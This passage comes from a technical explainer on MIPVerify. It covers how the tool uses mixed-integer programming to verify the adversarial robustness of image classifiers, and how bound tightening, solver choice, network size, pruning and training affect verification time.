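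In the two-pixel example, all three distances give 0.125, because the cheapest way to reach a tie is to raise x₁ by 0.125 and leave x₂ alone. On real images they differ. MIPVerify's tutorial works through the first picture in the MNIST test set, a handwritten 7, on a small network whose program has 60 binary variables. To make the network answer "9", the smallest possible changes are:

| Distance | Smallest change that gives "9" | Solve time |
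|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.046 at any one pixel | 43 seconds |
| l1 | 4.64 in total | 56 seconds |
| l2 | 0.705 | 815 seconds |

Making the classifier output "8" takes an l-infinity change of at least 0.104. When any wrong label counts in the tutorial, the smallest change is again 0.046, so this is the image's critical radius.

The solver log for one of the l-infinity runs records an upper and a lower bound on the distance, and the solver reaches the exact answer when the two meet. The upper bound comes from the closest adversarial example found so far, and the lower bound comes from the search tree.

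| Time | Nodes explored | Closest example so far | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 29 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 10 s | 254 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 19 s | 736 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 27 s | 892 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| 34 s | 1,255 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| 40 s | 1,734 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 43 s | 2,020 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The solver had the right picture after 34 seconds. It spent the other nine proving that no closer one existed.

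If the solver stops early, the two bounds may be too far apart to be useful. With a ten-second limit, the tutorial's solver returned an adversarial example at a distance of 0.205 and a lower bound of zero. Users can also stop the solver when it finds an adversarial example within a chosen distance, when the lower bound passes a chosen value, or when the two bounds are close enough together.

Those runs searched every valid picture. Restricting the search to a smaller box gives tighter bounds on the neurons, and the answer stays the same as long as the box contains the closest adversarial example. With a box of radius 0.05, the whole run took 14 seconds instead of more than 40. With a radius of 0.03, the solver proved in under a second that no picture in the box gets the label "9".

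In that last case, the solver reported the status "infeasible or unbounded". A program that minimises a distance can't be unbounded, since no distance is below zero, so it must be infeasible. This proves that there is no adversarial example within the allowed perturbations. The other main statuses are "optimal", which comes with the closest adversarial example, and "time limit", which means the solver stopped before establishing the exact distance.

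### MIPVerify as software

MIPVerify is a package for the programming language Julia. It describes its optimisation problems using JuMP, a Julia library, and works with any suitable solver that JuMP supports. MIPVerify's documentation recommends Gurobi for users who have a licence, or the open-source solver HiGHS. HiGHS can't minimise the l2 distance because it doesn't solve quadratic programs with integer variables, as AMPL's *HiGHS Changelog* noted in October 2026.

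The user builds the network from a list of layers. MIPVerify's *Layers* page covers fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs, max-pooling, normalisation, and the skip connections of residual networks, in which a layer also receives the output of an earlier one. The same code computes a layer's output when given numbers and adds the layer's constraints to the mixed-integer program when given JuMP variables. Sharing the code makes it less likely that the program describes a different network from the one that classifies pictures.

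Users can still make a mistake when importing weights from another library. PyTorch, for example, stores a layer's weights in a different order, and MIPVerify has functions to convert them. The documentation recommends checking the imported network's accuracy on the test set before verification, since users might otherwise get a valid proof about the wrong network.

One function, `find_adversarial_example`, handles a single picture. Its main options are:

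| Option | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures to search | all valid pictures | an l-infinity box, or blurs of the original |
| Distance to minimise | l1 | l-infinity, or l2 with a suitable solver |
| Objective | closest adversarial example | the one with the largest lead for a wrong label |
| Method for bounding neurons | a MILP for each bound | a linear program, or interval arithmetic |
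| Time limit for each bound (Gurobi and HiGHS) | 20 seconds | any |
| Minimum lead for the wrong label | 0 | any |

The defaults therefore don't perform the robustness query at a fixed epsilon, which requires the user to choose an l-infinity box and set its radius. The default method for bounding neurons is also more thorough than the one in the paper, where Tjeng and colleagues used nothing stronger than linear programs.

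If the solver runs out of time while bounding a neuron's input, it still has a proven bound, according to MIPVerify's *Core Operations* page. MIPVerify keeps the tighter of this bound and the interval bound.

A second function runs the search for many pictures and saves one row of results for each. MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* page describes an option to rerun the search only for pictures where the solver found neither an adversarial example nor a proof that none exists. A user can therefore start with a short time limit and use a longer one only for the unresolved pictures. Another option reruns the search for pictures that have an adversarial example but no proof that it is the closest.

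### How it differs from earlier MILP verifiers

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) wrote ReLU networks as MILPs before Tjeng and colleagues did, in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. Their verifier, now known as NSVerify, answers the more general query of whether any input in one set can produce an output in another, where linear constraints define both sets. They used it on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. For a range of positions with the pole leaning right, they proved that the network always rated a push to the right at least 100 points above a push to the left.

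NSVerify gives every ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and uses essentially the same four constraints as MIPVerify, but with one large constant M in place of every u and every −l. If M is too small, the program excludes inputs that the network can receive. In the two-pixel example at epsilon 0.2, the classifier is not robust, since (0.7, 0.5) gives the rival a score of 0.4. With M = 0.1, however, neither ReLU could output more than 0.1, so the rival could not score above 0.2 and the solver would wrongly report a proof of robustness.

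If M is too large, the answer is still correct but the relaxation is weak. With M = 1 at epsilon 0.1, the upper limit on each ReLU becomes y ≤ ½(z + 1), and the relaxation's bound on the margin falls from −0.05 to −0.85. A solver that used these constraints unchanged would need all seven nodes of the full search tree instead of five. It would need all seven even at epsilon 0.05, where MIPVerify needs only interval arithmetic.

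Lomuscio and Maganti also allowed for rounding errors. They let the values passed between layers deviate slightly from the network's equations, limited the total deviation to one millionth in most of their tests, and had the solver minimise it. They warned that rounding could otherwise make a reachable output look unreachable.

Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify with four earlier MILP verifiers, including NSVerify. Only one of the four used separate lower and upper bounds for each ReLU. None computed those bounds for the small box around the picture, which is what makes so many ReLUs stable. They also didn't start with bounds that were quick to compute and then spend more time only on the neurons that needed tighter ones.

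*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends MIPVerify's encoding to several pictures at once. Its complete verifier, BaVerLy, analyses each picture separately through the early layers, then merges pictures that switch on similar sets of neurons and verifies them with a single MILP. If the joint proof fails, the solver's answer identifies a picture that may not be robust, which BaVerLy then checks on its own. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the pictures one by one.

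## What do tight bounds cost, and what do they save?

For each image, MIPVerify first bounds the input of each ReLU and writes the MILP, then solves it. The first stage is the *build time* and the second is the *solve time*. Tighter bounds usually take longer to build but make the MILP quicker to solve. On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at epsilon 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues measured an average of 3.44 seconds of building and 0.08 seconds of solving per image, so building took 98% of the time.

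### Three ways to bound a neuron

Suppose a neuron receives z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each xᵢ comes from the previous layer and lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Write w⁺ for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0). Interval arithmetic gives

upper bound on z = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺uᵢ + wᵢ⁻lᵢ)

lower bound on z = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺lᵢ + wᵢ⁻uᵢ).

Interval arithmetic takes a few matrix multiplications per layer and no solver. Its bounds are exact in the first layer because the pixels vary independently, so MIPVerify uses only interval arithmetic there.

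Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds in later layers. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. An input x ranges from 0 to 1, two ReLUs receive x + 2 and 2 − x, and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs. The first output ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum between 3 and 5. But x cancels when the outputs are added, so the sum is always 4.

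A linear program accounts for the shared x. It contains the pixels and all the layers before the neuron, with each unstable ReLU replaced by its triangle relaxation. The solver maximises z to get the upper bound and minimises it to get the lower one. In the example, both bounds are 4. This method needs up to two linear programs per neuron, and the programs grow with depth because each includes all the earlier layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that this scales badly to deep and large networks.

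The tightest method also keeps the 0-or-1 variables of the earlier ReLUs, so each bound requires solving a MILP. If the solver finishes, the bound is exact, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs in the earlier layers.

As in any branch-and-bound search, the solver can stop early and still give a valid bound. If the best picture so far gives z = 0.3 and no remaining node allows more than 0.7, 0.7 is a valid upper bound, though it may be loose. Tjeng and colleagues make this point in response to an earlier MILP paper that claimed the opposite.

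| Method | What it takes into account | Work per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ranges of the previous layer's outputs | two weighted sums |
| Linear program | all earlier layers, with relaxed ReLUs | up to two linear programs |
| MILP | all earlier layers, with exact ReLUs | up to two MILPs |

### Progressive tightening

MIPVerify doesn't choose one method for the whole network. It starts with the cheapest and moves to a slower one only for neurons that still need it. In the version that Tjeng and colleagues tested, each ReLU after the first layer goes through these steps:

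1. Compute the interval upper bound. If it is zero or less, the ReLU is always off, so stop.
2. Compute the interval lower bound. If it is zero or more, the ReLU is always on, so stop.
3. Maximise z with a linear program and keep the smaller of the two upper bounds. If it is zero or less, stop.
4. Minimise z with a linear program and keep the larger of the two lower bounds. If it is zero or more, stop.
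5. Otherwise, treat the ReLU as unstable and use the best l and u in its constraints.

MIPVerify therefore solves zero, one or two linear programs for each ReLU. If the neuron in the example above also subtracts 3.5 and feeds a ReLU, the ReLU's input is always 0.5, but the intervals give a range from −0.5 to 1.5, which includes both negative and positive values. The linear program in step 3 lowers the upper bound to 0.5, which is still positive. The linear program in step 4 then raises the lower bound to 0.5, so MIPVerify can replace the ReLU with its input.

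Bound tightening can stop once the sign of a ReLU's input is known without weakening the encoding, because the encoding of a stable ReLU doesn't contain l or u. For example, an upper bound of −0.1 already fixes the output at 0, so lowering the bound to −5 wouldn't change it. A loose upper bound on an always-on ReLU can still widen the intervals in the next layer. If that leaves the sign of a neuron's input there undetermined, linear programs compute its bounds using the exact equation y = z for the earlier ReLU.

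MIPVerify likewise stops tightening the bounds on a label's score once it can rule that label out.

The current code also stops a solve early if the bound it has proved passes the cutoff, according to MIPVerify's *Core Operations* page. An optimised bound should never be looser than the interval bound, so the program raises an error if the solver returns a looser one. If the solver stops for any reason other than finding an optimal answer or reaching the time limit, MIPVerify issues a warning and uses the interval bound.

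Much of the saving comes from the size of the first layer, whose neurons need no linear programs. In the network with 4,804 ReLUs, that layer has 3,136 of them, from 16 filters that each cover 14 × 14 positions. The remaining 1,668 neurons could need at most two programs each, or 3,336 per image, but most need none because interval bounds already fix their signs.

### What happens without each part of the method

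Tjeng and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time and verifying the same network at epsilon 0.1. They ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on a virtual machine with 8 virtual CPUs at 2.20 GHz and 8 GB of memory.

| Version (measurements of 2017–2019) | Mean build time | Mean solve time | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0% |
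| Bounds for all valid pictures | 1.49 s, after 3,593 s of one-off work | 56.47 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 | 3% |

Skipping the interval step and going straight to linear programs more than doubles the build time. The mean number of nodes stays at 1.91, which is consistent with the interval step saving work without weakening the encoding.

The next version computes bounds that hold for every valid image, from all black to all white, and adds the epsilon box only afterwards. These bounds are the same for every test image, so they need to be computed only once. That took about an hour, or 0.36 seconds per image over a test set of 10,000. The remaining 1.49 seconds per image are presumably spent mostly on writing out the program.

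Fewer ReLUs are stable over such a large set of inputs, so the solver gets more 0-or-1 variables and looser triangle relaxations, and its mean time rises about 700-fold. The full method takes roughly two extra seconds to bound neurons for the particular image, which saves 56 seconds of solving.

The last version sets M to the larger of −l and u, then uses −M and M as the bounds in the ReLU's constraints. Take a ReLU whose input ranges from −0.1 to 1.9. When the input is 0, the usual relaxation allows an output of up to 0.095. With bounds of −1.9 and 1.9, it allows up to 0.95, ten times as much.

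Symmetric bounds also raise the build time to more than an hour per image, probably because a range from −M to M always contains zero, so no ReLU can be identified as stable. All 4,804 ReLUs would then need a 0-or-1 variable, and the linear programs for later layers would need to include a triangle relaxation for every earlier ReLU. At this rate, the whole test set would take 532 days on the same machine, compared with about ten hours for the full method.

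None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues used these tests in place of a direct comparison. They concluded that MIPVerify should be several orders of magnitude faster than the three verifiers with symmetric bounds. The inference is reasonable, but the tests used a weakened MIPVerify rather than the earlier programs.

The full method has so little solving left because its bounds show that most of the ReLUs are stable. On average, only 121 of the 4,804 remain unstable.

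### What linear programs add to intervals

None of these tests uses interval arithmetic alone, so they don't show how much the linear programs help. Xiao and colleagues provide partial evidence. They trained an MNIST network of the same design on PGD examples, removed many of its small weights and rarely used ReLUs, and counted the unstable ReLUs per image at epsilon 0.1.

| Layer | Unstable according to intervals | Unstable according to MIPVerify |
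|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 188.4 | 185.3 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 31.7 |
| Total | 319.5 | 278.2 |

The counts for the first layer match because intervals are exact there. In the second layer, intervals miss only about three stable ReLUs, but in the third they give more than twice as many unstable ReLUs as MIPVerify does. Errors build up with depth because each layer's intervals are computed from the previous layer's.

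Outside the first layer, intervals leave about 258 neurons unsettled, which means up to 517 linear programs per image. These programs settle only about 41 ReLUs, but that cuts the worst-case number of activation patterns by a factor of 2^41, or about two trillion. They also tighten the triangles of the ReLUs that remain unstable.

Tighter bounds help less on some networks. For one network that Xiao and colleagues trained and tested at epsilon 0.3, interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by only 18.5%.

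Some methods fall between interval arithmetic and linear programs. Xiao and colleagues improved interval arithmetic by substituting the equation for any ReLU that is always on, which lets terms cancel as x did in their example. On the network in the table, this cut the overcount in the third layer from 120.5% to 36.8% without any linear programs. They used this method to estimate bounds during training. Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding intermediate methods to the verifier itself to reduce the build time further. Bound propagation, which today's verifiers run on GPUs, is one such method.

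### Build time and solve time on other networks

Xiao and colleagues also recorded the two times separately for a range of networks. The first four rows below show one MNIST design at epsilon 0.1, each adding a change to the row before. The last row is a larger, six-layer network.

| Network (measurements of 2018) | Unstable ReLUs | Mean build time | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training only | 1,517.9 | 650.93 s | 2,970.43 s |
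| Plus a penalty on the size of the weights | 505.3 | 79.13 s | 21.99 s |
| Plus tiny weights set to zero | 502.7 | 19.30 s | 11.71 s |
| Plus rarely used ReLUs removed | 278.2 | 9.61 s | 6.43 s |
| Larger network, trained to have stable ReLUs | 119.5 | 156.74 s | 0.27 s |

Solving takes most of the time only in the first row. There, MIPVerify spent almost 11 minutes per image on bounds and still left about 1,500 unstable ReLUs. Linear programs can't fix the sign of a ReLU's input if it is positive at some points in the box and negative at others. Even with a one-hour limit per image, MIPVerify proved robustness for only 19 of the 100 images tested.

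Setting tiny weights to zero hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs, but it cut the build time by three quarters. Each linear program then has fewer terms, so the solver solves it faster.

On the larger network, MIPVerify took 580 times as long to build the program as to solve it. Xiao and colleagues mostly report solve times, which leave out the build time. Their headline figure for MNIST at epsilon 0.1 is 0.49 seconds per image, but building the program took another 4.98 seconds. Their 120-second limit evidently applied only to the solve, since the larger network's average build time exceeds it.

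Bound tightening can also require a lot of computation outside robustness verification. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) used ReLU networks to approximate industrial processes inside optimisation problems. Bound tightening took up most of the solution time for the large networks, although the paper found that the more computationally intensive procedures could still be worthwhile.

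### Are MILP bounds worth the extra time?

MIPVerify currently bounds unsettled neurons with MILPs by default, spending up to 20 seconds on each bound. If all 517 solves for the network in the layer-by-layer table ran to that limit, one image would take almost three hours. This is an upper limit, because a solve that settles the sign early takes less time.

The evidence for computing bounds with MILPs rather than linear programs is mixed. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) computed both kinds of bound for 96 fully connected MNIST networks, using Gurobi 9.1.2 and allowing up to an hour per bound. The two kinds were usually very close, and the linear programs took much less time. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear program's bound was twice the size of the MILP's.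 The relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer.

They then used the bounds to search for adversarial examples at epsilon 0.18, using ten images for each of four architectures and allowing an hour per problem. They also tested a very crude bound that gives every neuron in a layer the same range. The solver finished the most problems with MILP bounds, but linear-program bounds did better overall at getting the solver within 1% of the optimum. Even the crude bounds worked well on shallow networks, while MILP bounds worked best on the deepest ones.

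The hour for each problem didn't include the time spent computing the bounds, so the comparison favours MILP bounds. That is fair if a user can reuse the same bounds for many problems, but less fair for local robustness, where each image has its own box and needs its own bounds. Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb, and also suggest a hybrid with crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle layers and MILPs in the deepest layers.

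*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses only linear programs, on the grounds that computing MILP bounds soon takes more time than they save later. MIPVerify's MILP bounds take less time than the ones Badilla and colleagues tested, because it has a 20-second limit and stops early once the sign is known. Still, someone verifying a shallow network would probably do well to try the linear-program option before accepting the default.

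The best choice also depends on how long the user can wait. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) compared several ways of computing bounds before solving the MILP with Gurobi. Intervals and bound propagation verified more queries when the time budget was short, but optimisation-based bounds verified more when it was longer. The paper's own method, which breaks the optimisation into smaller pieces, verified more queries in less time than the standard version and settled three that had been difficult for leading complete verifiers.

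### How much does the solver matter?

The choice of solver affects both stages, because the solver handles the linear programs for the bounds and the final MILP. Tjeng and colleagues ran three solvers on the network with 4,804 ReLUs at epsilon 0.1. The unresolved images account for the gaps between the error bounds given earlier.

| Solver (measurements of 2017–2019) | Mean time per image | Unresolved images out of 10,000 |
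|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 7.5.2 | 3.52 s | 0 |
| Cbc | 18.92 s | 52 |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | 380 |

Cbc took about five times as long as Gurobi, and GLPK took about ten times as long. The GLPK figure probably understates the difference. If GLPK had used the full 1,200 seconds on each of its 380 unresolved images, those images alone would have brought the mean to 45.6 seconds, which is above the reported mean. Either some runs stopped earlier or the mean leaves them out.

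The comparison doesn't include HiGHS, and Gurobi has gone through several major versions since. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen ran MIPVerify in 2025 with Gurobi 12.0.1, using eight threads on a server with AMD EPYC processors. Their smallest convolutional network had 3,604 ReLUs, and they had trained it on PGD examples. At epsilon 0.1, MIPVerify took 27.86 hours for the first 100 MNIST test images, or about 19 minutes for each of the 88 that the network classified correctly.

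A newer solver on a smaller network took over 300 times as long per image as the 2017–2019 run, a far larger difference than that between Gurobi and GLPK. The two networks had different weights, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen bounded neurons with MILPs instead of linear programs, so this doesn't mean that Gurobi has become slower.

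## How does run time grow with the size of the network?

A network with 500 ReLUs can take far longer to verify than one with 48,064. Tjeng and colleagues found this when they ran MIPVerify on five MNIST networks at epsilon 0.1, with the same solver and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

| Network and training method (measurements of 2017–2019) | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Mean time per image |
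|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200, PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s |
| One hidden layer of 500, semidefinite certificate | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |
| Small convolutional, Kolter and Wong | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, Kolter and Wong | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took 39 times as long as the other. Across the five networks, mean time has a rank correlation of −0.05 with total ReLUs, 0.6 with unstable ReLUs, and 0.7 with the number of wrong labels that MIPVerify could not rule out. Five networks are too few to separate the effects of unstable ReLUs and remaining wrong labels, especially since both counts depend on how tight the bounds are.

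The solver branches only on unstable ReLUs, which make up less than 1% of the large convolutional network and 60% of the 500-ReLU one.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built an extreme case. Their first layer computes t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) for each pixel x, where α is at or below the bottom of the pixel's allowed range and β is at or above the top. Both ReLUs output zero over that range, so every allowed image produces the same constant t, and the rest of the network can be any size. Four of the five verifiers they tested proved all five of these instances, in 3.6 to 5.6 seconds on average. The fifth did not support the network's format.

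The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain the run times in the table. The 500-ReLU network and the largest one have about 300 unstable ReLUs each, but the smaller network took almost seven times as long. Training probably accounts for much of this difference. The largest network was trained with Kolter and Wong's method to do well on a bound from linear programming, and MIPVerify's solver also uses linear programs to discard cases. The 500-ReLU network was trained to do well on a bound from semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation. That bound proved robustness for 372 images on which MIPVerify ran out of time.

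### A residual network with 107,496 ReLUs

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a residual network for CIFAR-10, also trained with Kolter and Wong's method. It had 107,496 ReLUs, of which an average of 1,906 were unstable at epsilon 8/255. Verification took a mean of only 15.23 seconds per image, although no complete verifier had previously handled a network close to this size.

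This mean may be misleading, because the network misclassified 72.93% of the test images before any perturbation, and a misclassified image needs no search. Tjeng and colleagues don't state whether their means include such images. If they are included and took almost no time, the other 27% averaged about 56 seconds each. The same correction hardly matters for the five MNIST networks, which all had test errors below 5%.

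Even 56 seconds is less than half the mean time for the small PGD-trained network, though that network has 22 times fewer ReLUs and 3.5 times fewer unstable ones. Kolter and Wong's training again seems to be the reason, since the solver needed three nodes or fewer for 95% of the images.

About 31 of the 10,000 images (0.31%) were still unresolved at the time limit. If each used the full 1,200 seconds, together they took about a quarter of the total time.

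### A few images take most of the time

Search effort is just as uneven on the other networks. On five of the six networks, Gurobi settled at least half of the images without branching on any ReLU, which it records as zero nodes.

| Network (measurements of 2017–2019) | Median nodes | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum | 10,000 images at the mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200, PGD | 0 | 3 | 2,129 | 103,481 | 10 hours |
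| One hidden layer of 500, semidefinite | 39 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,887 | 36 days |
| Small convolutional, Kolter and Wong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,387 | 10 hours |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 0 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 50,360 | 16 days |
| Large convolutional, Kolter and Wong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20,784 | 5 days |
| Residual, CIFAR-10, Kolter and Wong | 0 | 3 | 1,339 | 5,022 | 42 hours |

On the small PGD-trained network, the solver explores a mean of 750 nodes per image, although the median is zero. The 90th percentile is 201 nodes, so the hardest tenth of the images account for at least three quarters of the total. On the network of the same design trained by Kolter and Wong, the hardest 1% of images account for about 98% of the nodes.

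Extrapolating from a short trial run can therefore badly underestimate the run time for a full test set, because a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none of the hardest 1%.

Run time also depends on the size of the linear program at each node, so the number of nodes doesn't measure it directly. MIPVerify needed 103,481 nodes for one image on the 400-ReLU network, but it still settled every image within the time limit because each linear program was small. On the 500-ReLU network it never used more than 29,887 nodes, probably because the time limit stopped the longest searches.

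The last column is for eight processor cores working on one image at a time. Tjeng and colleagues note that ten hours is of the same order as the time taken to train each of those networks on a single GPU. Users can split the images across machines, so 16 days becomes less than a day on 20 machines, unless a single image takes very long. But about 300 images are still unresolved after those 16 days because they reached the 1,200-second limit, and 1,645 are unresolved after the 36 days for the 500-ReLU network.

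Verifying the PGD-trained networks of Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen would take even longer. At the rate they measured in 2025 for their smallest convolutional network at epsilon 0.1, verifying the full MNIST test set would take about 116 days.

### What a larger network does cost

Total size still affects the time needed to build the program. The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the small one trained by the same method, and took 13 times as long to verify. The solver explored an average of only 8 nodes per image for the large network and 2 for the small one, so most of the extra 43 seconds probably went into bounding neurons.

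Xiao and colleagues trained the same large design for CIFAR-10 and timed the two stages separately. Building the program took an average of 336 seconds per image at epsilon 2/255 and 402 seconds at 8/255, while solving it took 30 and 20 seconds. On the small design, building took between 24 and 73 seconds.

Depth matters as well. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen ran MIPVerify on the first 100 MNIST test images at epsilon 0.03 for three PGD-trained networks.

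| Network (measurements of 2025) | ReLUs | Total time | Time per correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hidden layers of 100 | 500 | 11.71 hours | 7.6 minutes |
| Six hidden layers of 100 | 600 | 18.85 hours | 12.3 minutes |
| Medium convolutional | 5,704 | 31.98 hours | 19.2 minutes |

Adding the sixth layer increased the number of ReLUs by 20% and the run time by 61%. The convolutional network has almost ten times as many ReLUs as the six-layer network, but verifying it took only 56% longer per correctly classified image.

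In one comparison, the larger network was faster to verify. MIPVerify needed about two hours for 100 images of a single digit at epsilon 0.05 on the smallest convolutional network, which has 3,604 ReLUs. The five-layer network has only 500 ReLUs but took roughly five to ten times as long for the same digits, even at the smaller epsilon of 0.03. The two networks differ in training as well as architecture, since the convolutional one was trained against larger perturbations.

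Run time varied as much with the digit as with the extra layer. On the five-layer network, verifying 100 images of the digit 1 took 23.63 hours, while 100 images of the digit 2 took 8.80 hours. For the digit 0, the six-layer network was faster than the five-layer one, at 11.50 hours against 13.87. This single pair of networks is therefore weak evidence for any general rule about depth.

### Removing small weights

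Changing a network's weights can make it faster to verify, even if its architecture stays the same. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in the slow 500-ReLU network were close to zero. They set the smallest ones to zero and scaled up the rest to keep the sum of the absolute values in each layer the same. This could help by shrinking the integer program and by reducing the numerical problems that solvers have when coefficients differ greatly in size.

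| First-layer weights set to zero (measurements of 2017–2019) | Mean time | Timed out | Test error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312.4 s | 16.45% | 4.18% | 14.36% to 30.81% |
| 50% | 196.0 s | 10.65% | 4.22% | 14.60% to 25.25% |
| 80% | 69.7 s | 3.23% | 4.22% | 15.03% to 18.26% |
| 90% | 22.2 s | 0.79% | 4.93% | 17.97% to 18.76% |

In the last three rows, they also set a quarter of the second layer's weights to zero.

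Removing 80% of the first layer's weights made verification 4.5 times as fast, and the network misclassified only four more of the 10,000 test images. Removing 90% made it 14 times as fast but added 75 misclassified images.

The effect on robustness is harder to determine. The lower bound on adversarial error rises from row to row, but this could be simply because the solver finishes more images and finds more adversarial examples. The upper bound is more informative because it should fall as fewer images time out. It does fall until the last step, where it rises from 18.26% to 18.76%. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that removing the last 10% probably made the network less robust.

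The sparse network is also a different classifier, so a proof about it doesn't apply to the original. Anyone who wants the faster proofs has to use the sparse version.

Training on adversarial examples already encourages small weights. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a linear network, where each score is a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who can change every pixel by epsilon can change a score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against the attacker pushes this sum down. L1 regularisation, a standard way to drive weights to zero, penalises the same sum.

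PGD training alone leaves many ReLUs unstable. In Xiao and colleagues' network, adding a penalty cut the number from about 1,500 to about 500. Tjeng and colleagues also used such a penalty for their small PGD-trained network, which fits its count of 546 unstable ReLUs. Without the penalty, the mean run time would probably have been well above 135.74 seconds.

### Training a network to have stable ReLUs

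Robust training tends to make ReLUs stable as a side effect. Tjeng and colleagues found many stable ReLUs under all three training methods in their MNIST table, and believe that the need to give steady answers across the box is what produces them. Xiao and colleagues made stability an explicit goal of training. For each ReLU, with bounds l and u on its input, they added this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

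−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is positive for a stable ReLU and negative for an unstable one, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A stable ReLU with bounds 1 and 3 therefore contributes almost −1, an unstable ReLU with bounds −1 and 1 contributes 0, and an unstable ReLU with bounds −2 and 2 contributes almost 1.

The smooth penalty has a slope that training can follow, whereas a simple count of unstable ReLUs doesn't change when the weights change slightly. The slope is steepest where u·l is −1. At bounds of −2 and 2 it is only 1% as steep, so the penalty has little effect on ReLUs that are already very unstable.

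The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which never labels an unstable ReLU as stable, so the penalty covers every ReLU that is really unstable.

The table compares networks of the small convolutional design, trained with and without the penalty. Both versions also had the l1 penalty, and Xiao and colleagues had removed their tiny weights and rarely used ReLUs.

| Dataset and epsilon (measurements of 2018) | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time | Mean build and solve time | Test accuracy |
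|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 16.0 → 5.5 s | 98.94% → 98.68% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 16.6 → 5.6 s | 98.40% → 98.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 16.9 → 7.1 s | 97.75% → 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 88.2 → 66.1 s | 64.64% → 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 156.2 → 61.2 s | 50.69% → 40.45% |

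Xiao and colleagues report that solving became 4 to 13 times as fast on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10. With build time included, the speedups were 2.4 to 3 times on MNIST, and 1.3 and 2.6 times on CIFAR-10.

This lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points at the smaller epsilon and 10 at the larger one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. Users can also choose a heavier penalty. On MNIST at epsilon 0.1, the heaviest one Xiao and colleagues describe cut unstable ReLUs by 84%, made verification 65 times as fast, and lowered accuracy by one point.

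The share of images that MIPVerify could prove robust rose in all five settings. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the share almost tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%. Even so, the original network may well have been more robust than the new one, with a larger share of images that the solver couldn't settle in 120 seconds. The original network's true adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, the share of images that survived a PGD attack. The new network's is between 20.27% and 22.74%, an upper bound based on the adversarial examples that MIPVerify found.

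On MNIST at epsilon 0.1, the penalty seems to have helped with almost no downside. True robust accuracy lies between 91.58% and 94.45% for the original network and between 94.33% and 94.38% for the new one, so it fell by at most 0.12 points, while the uncertainty shrank from 2.87 points to 0.05.

### Making a network harder without changing its answers

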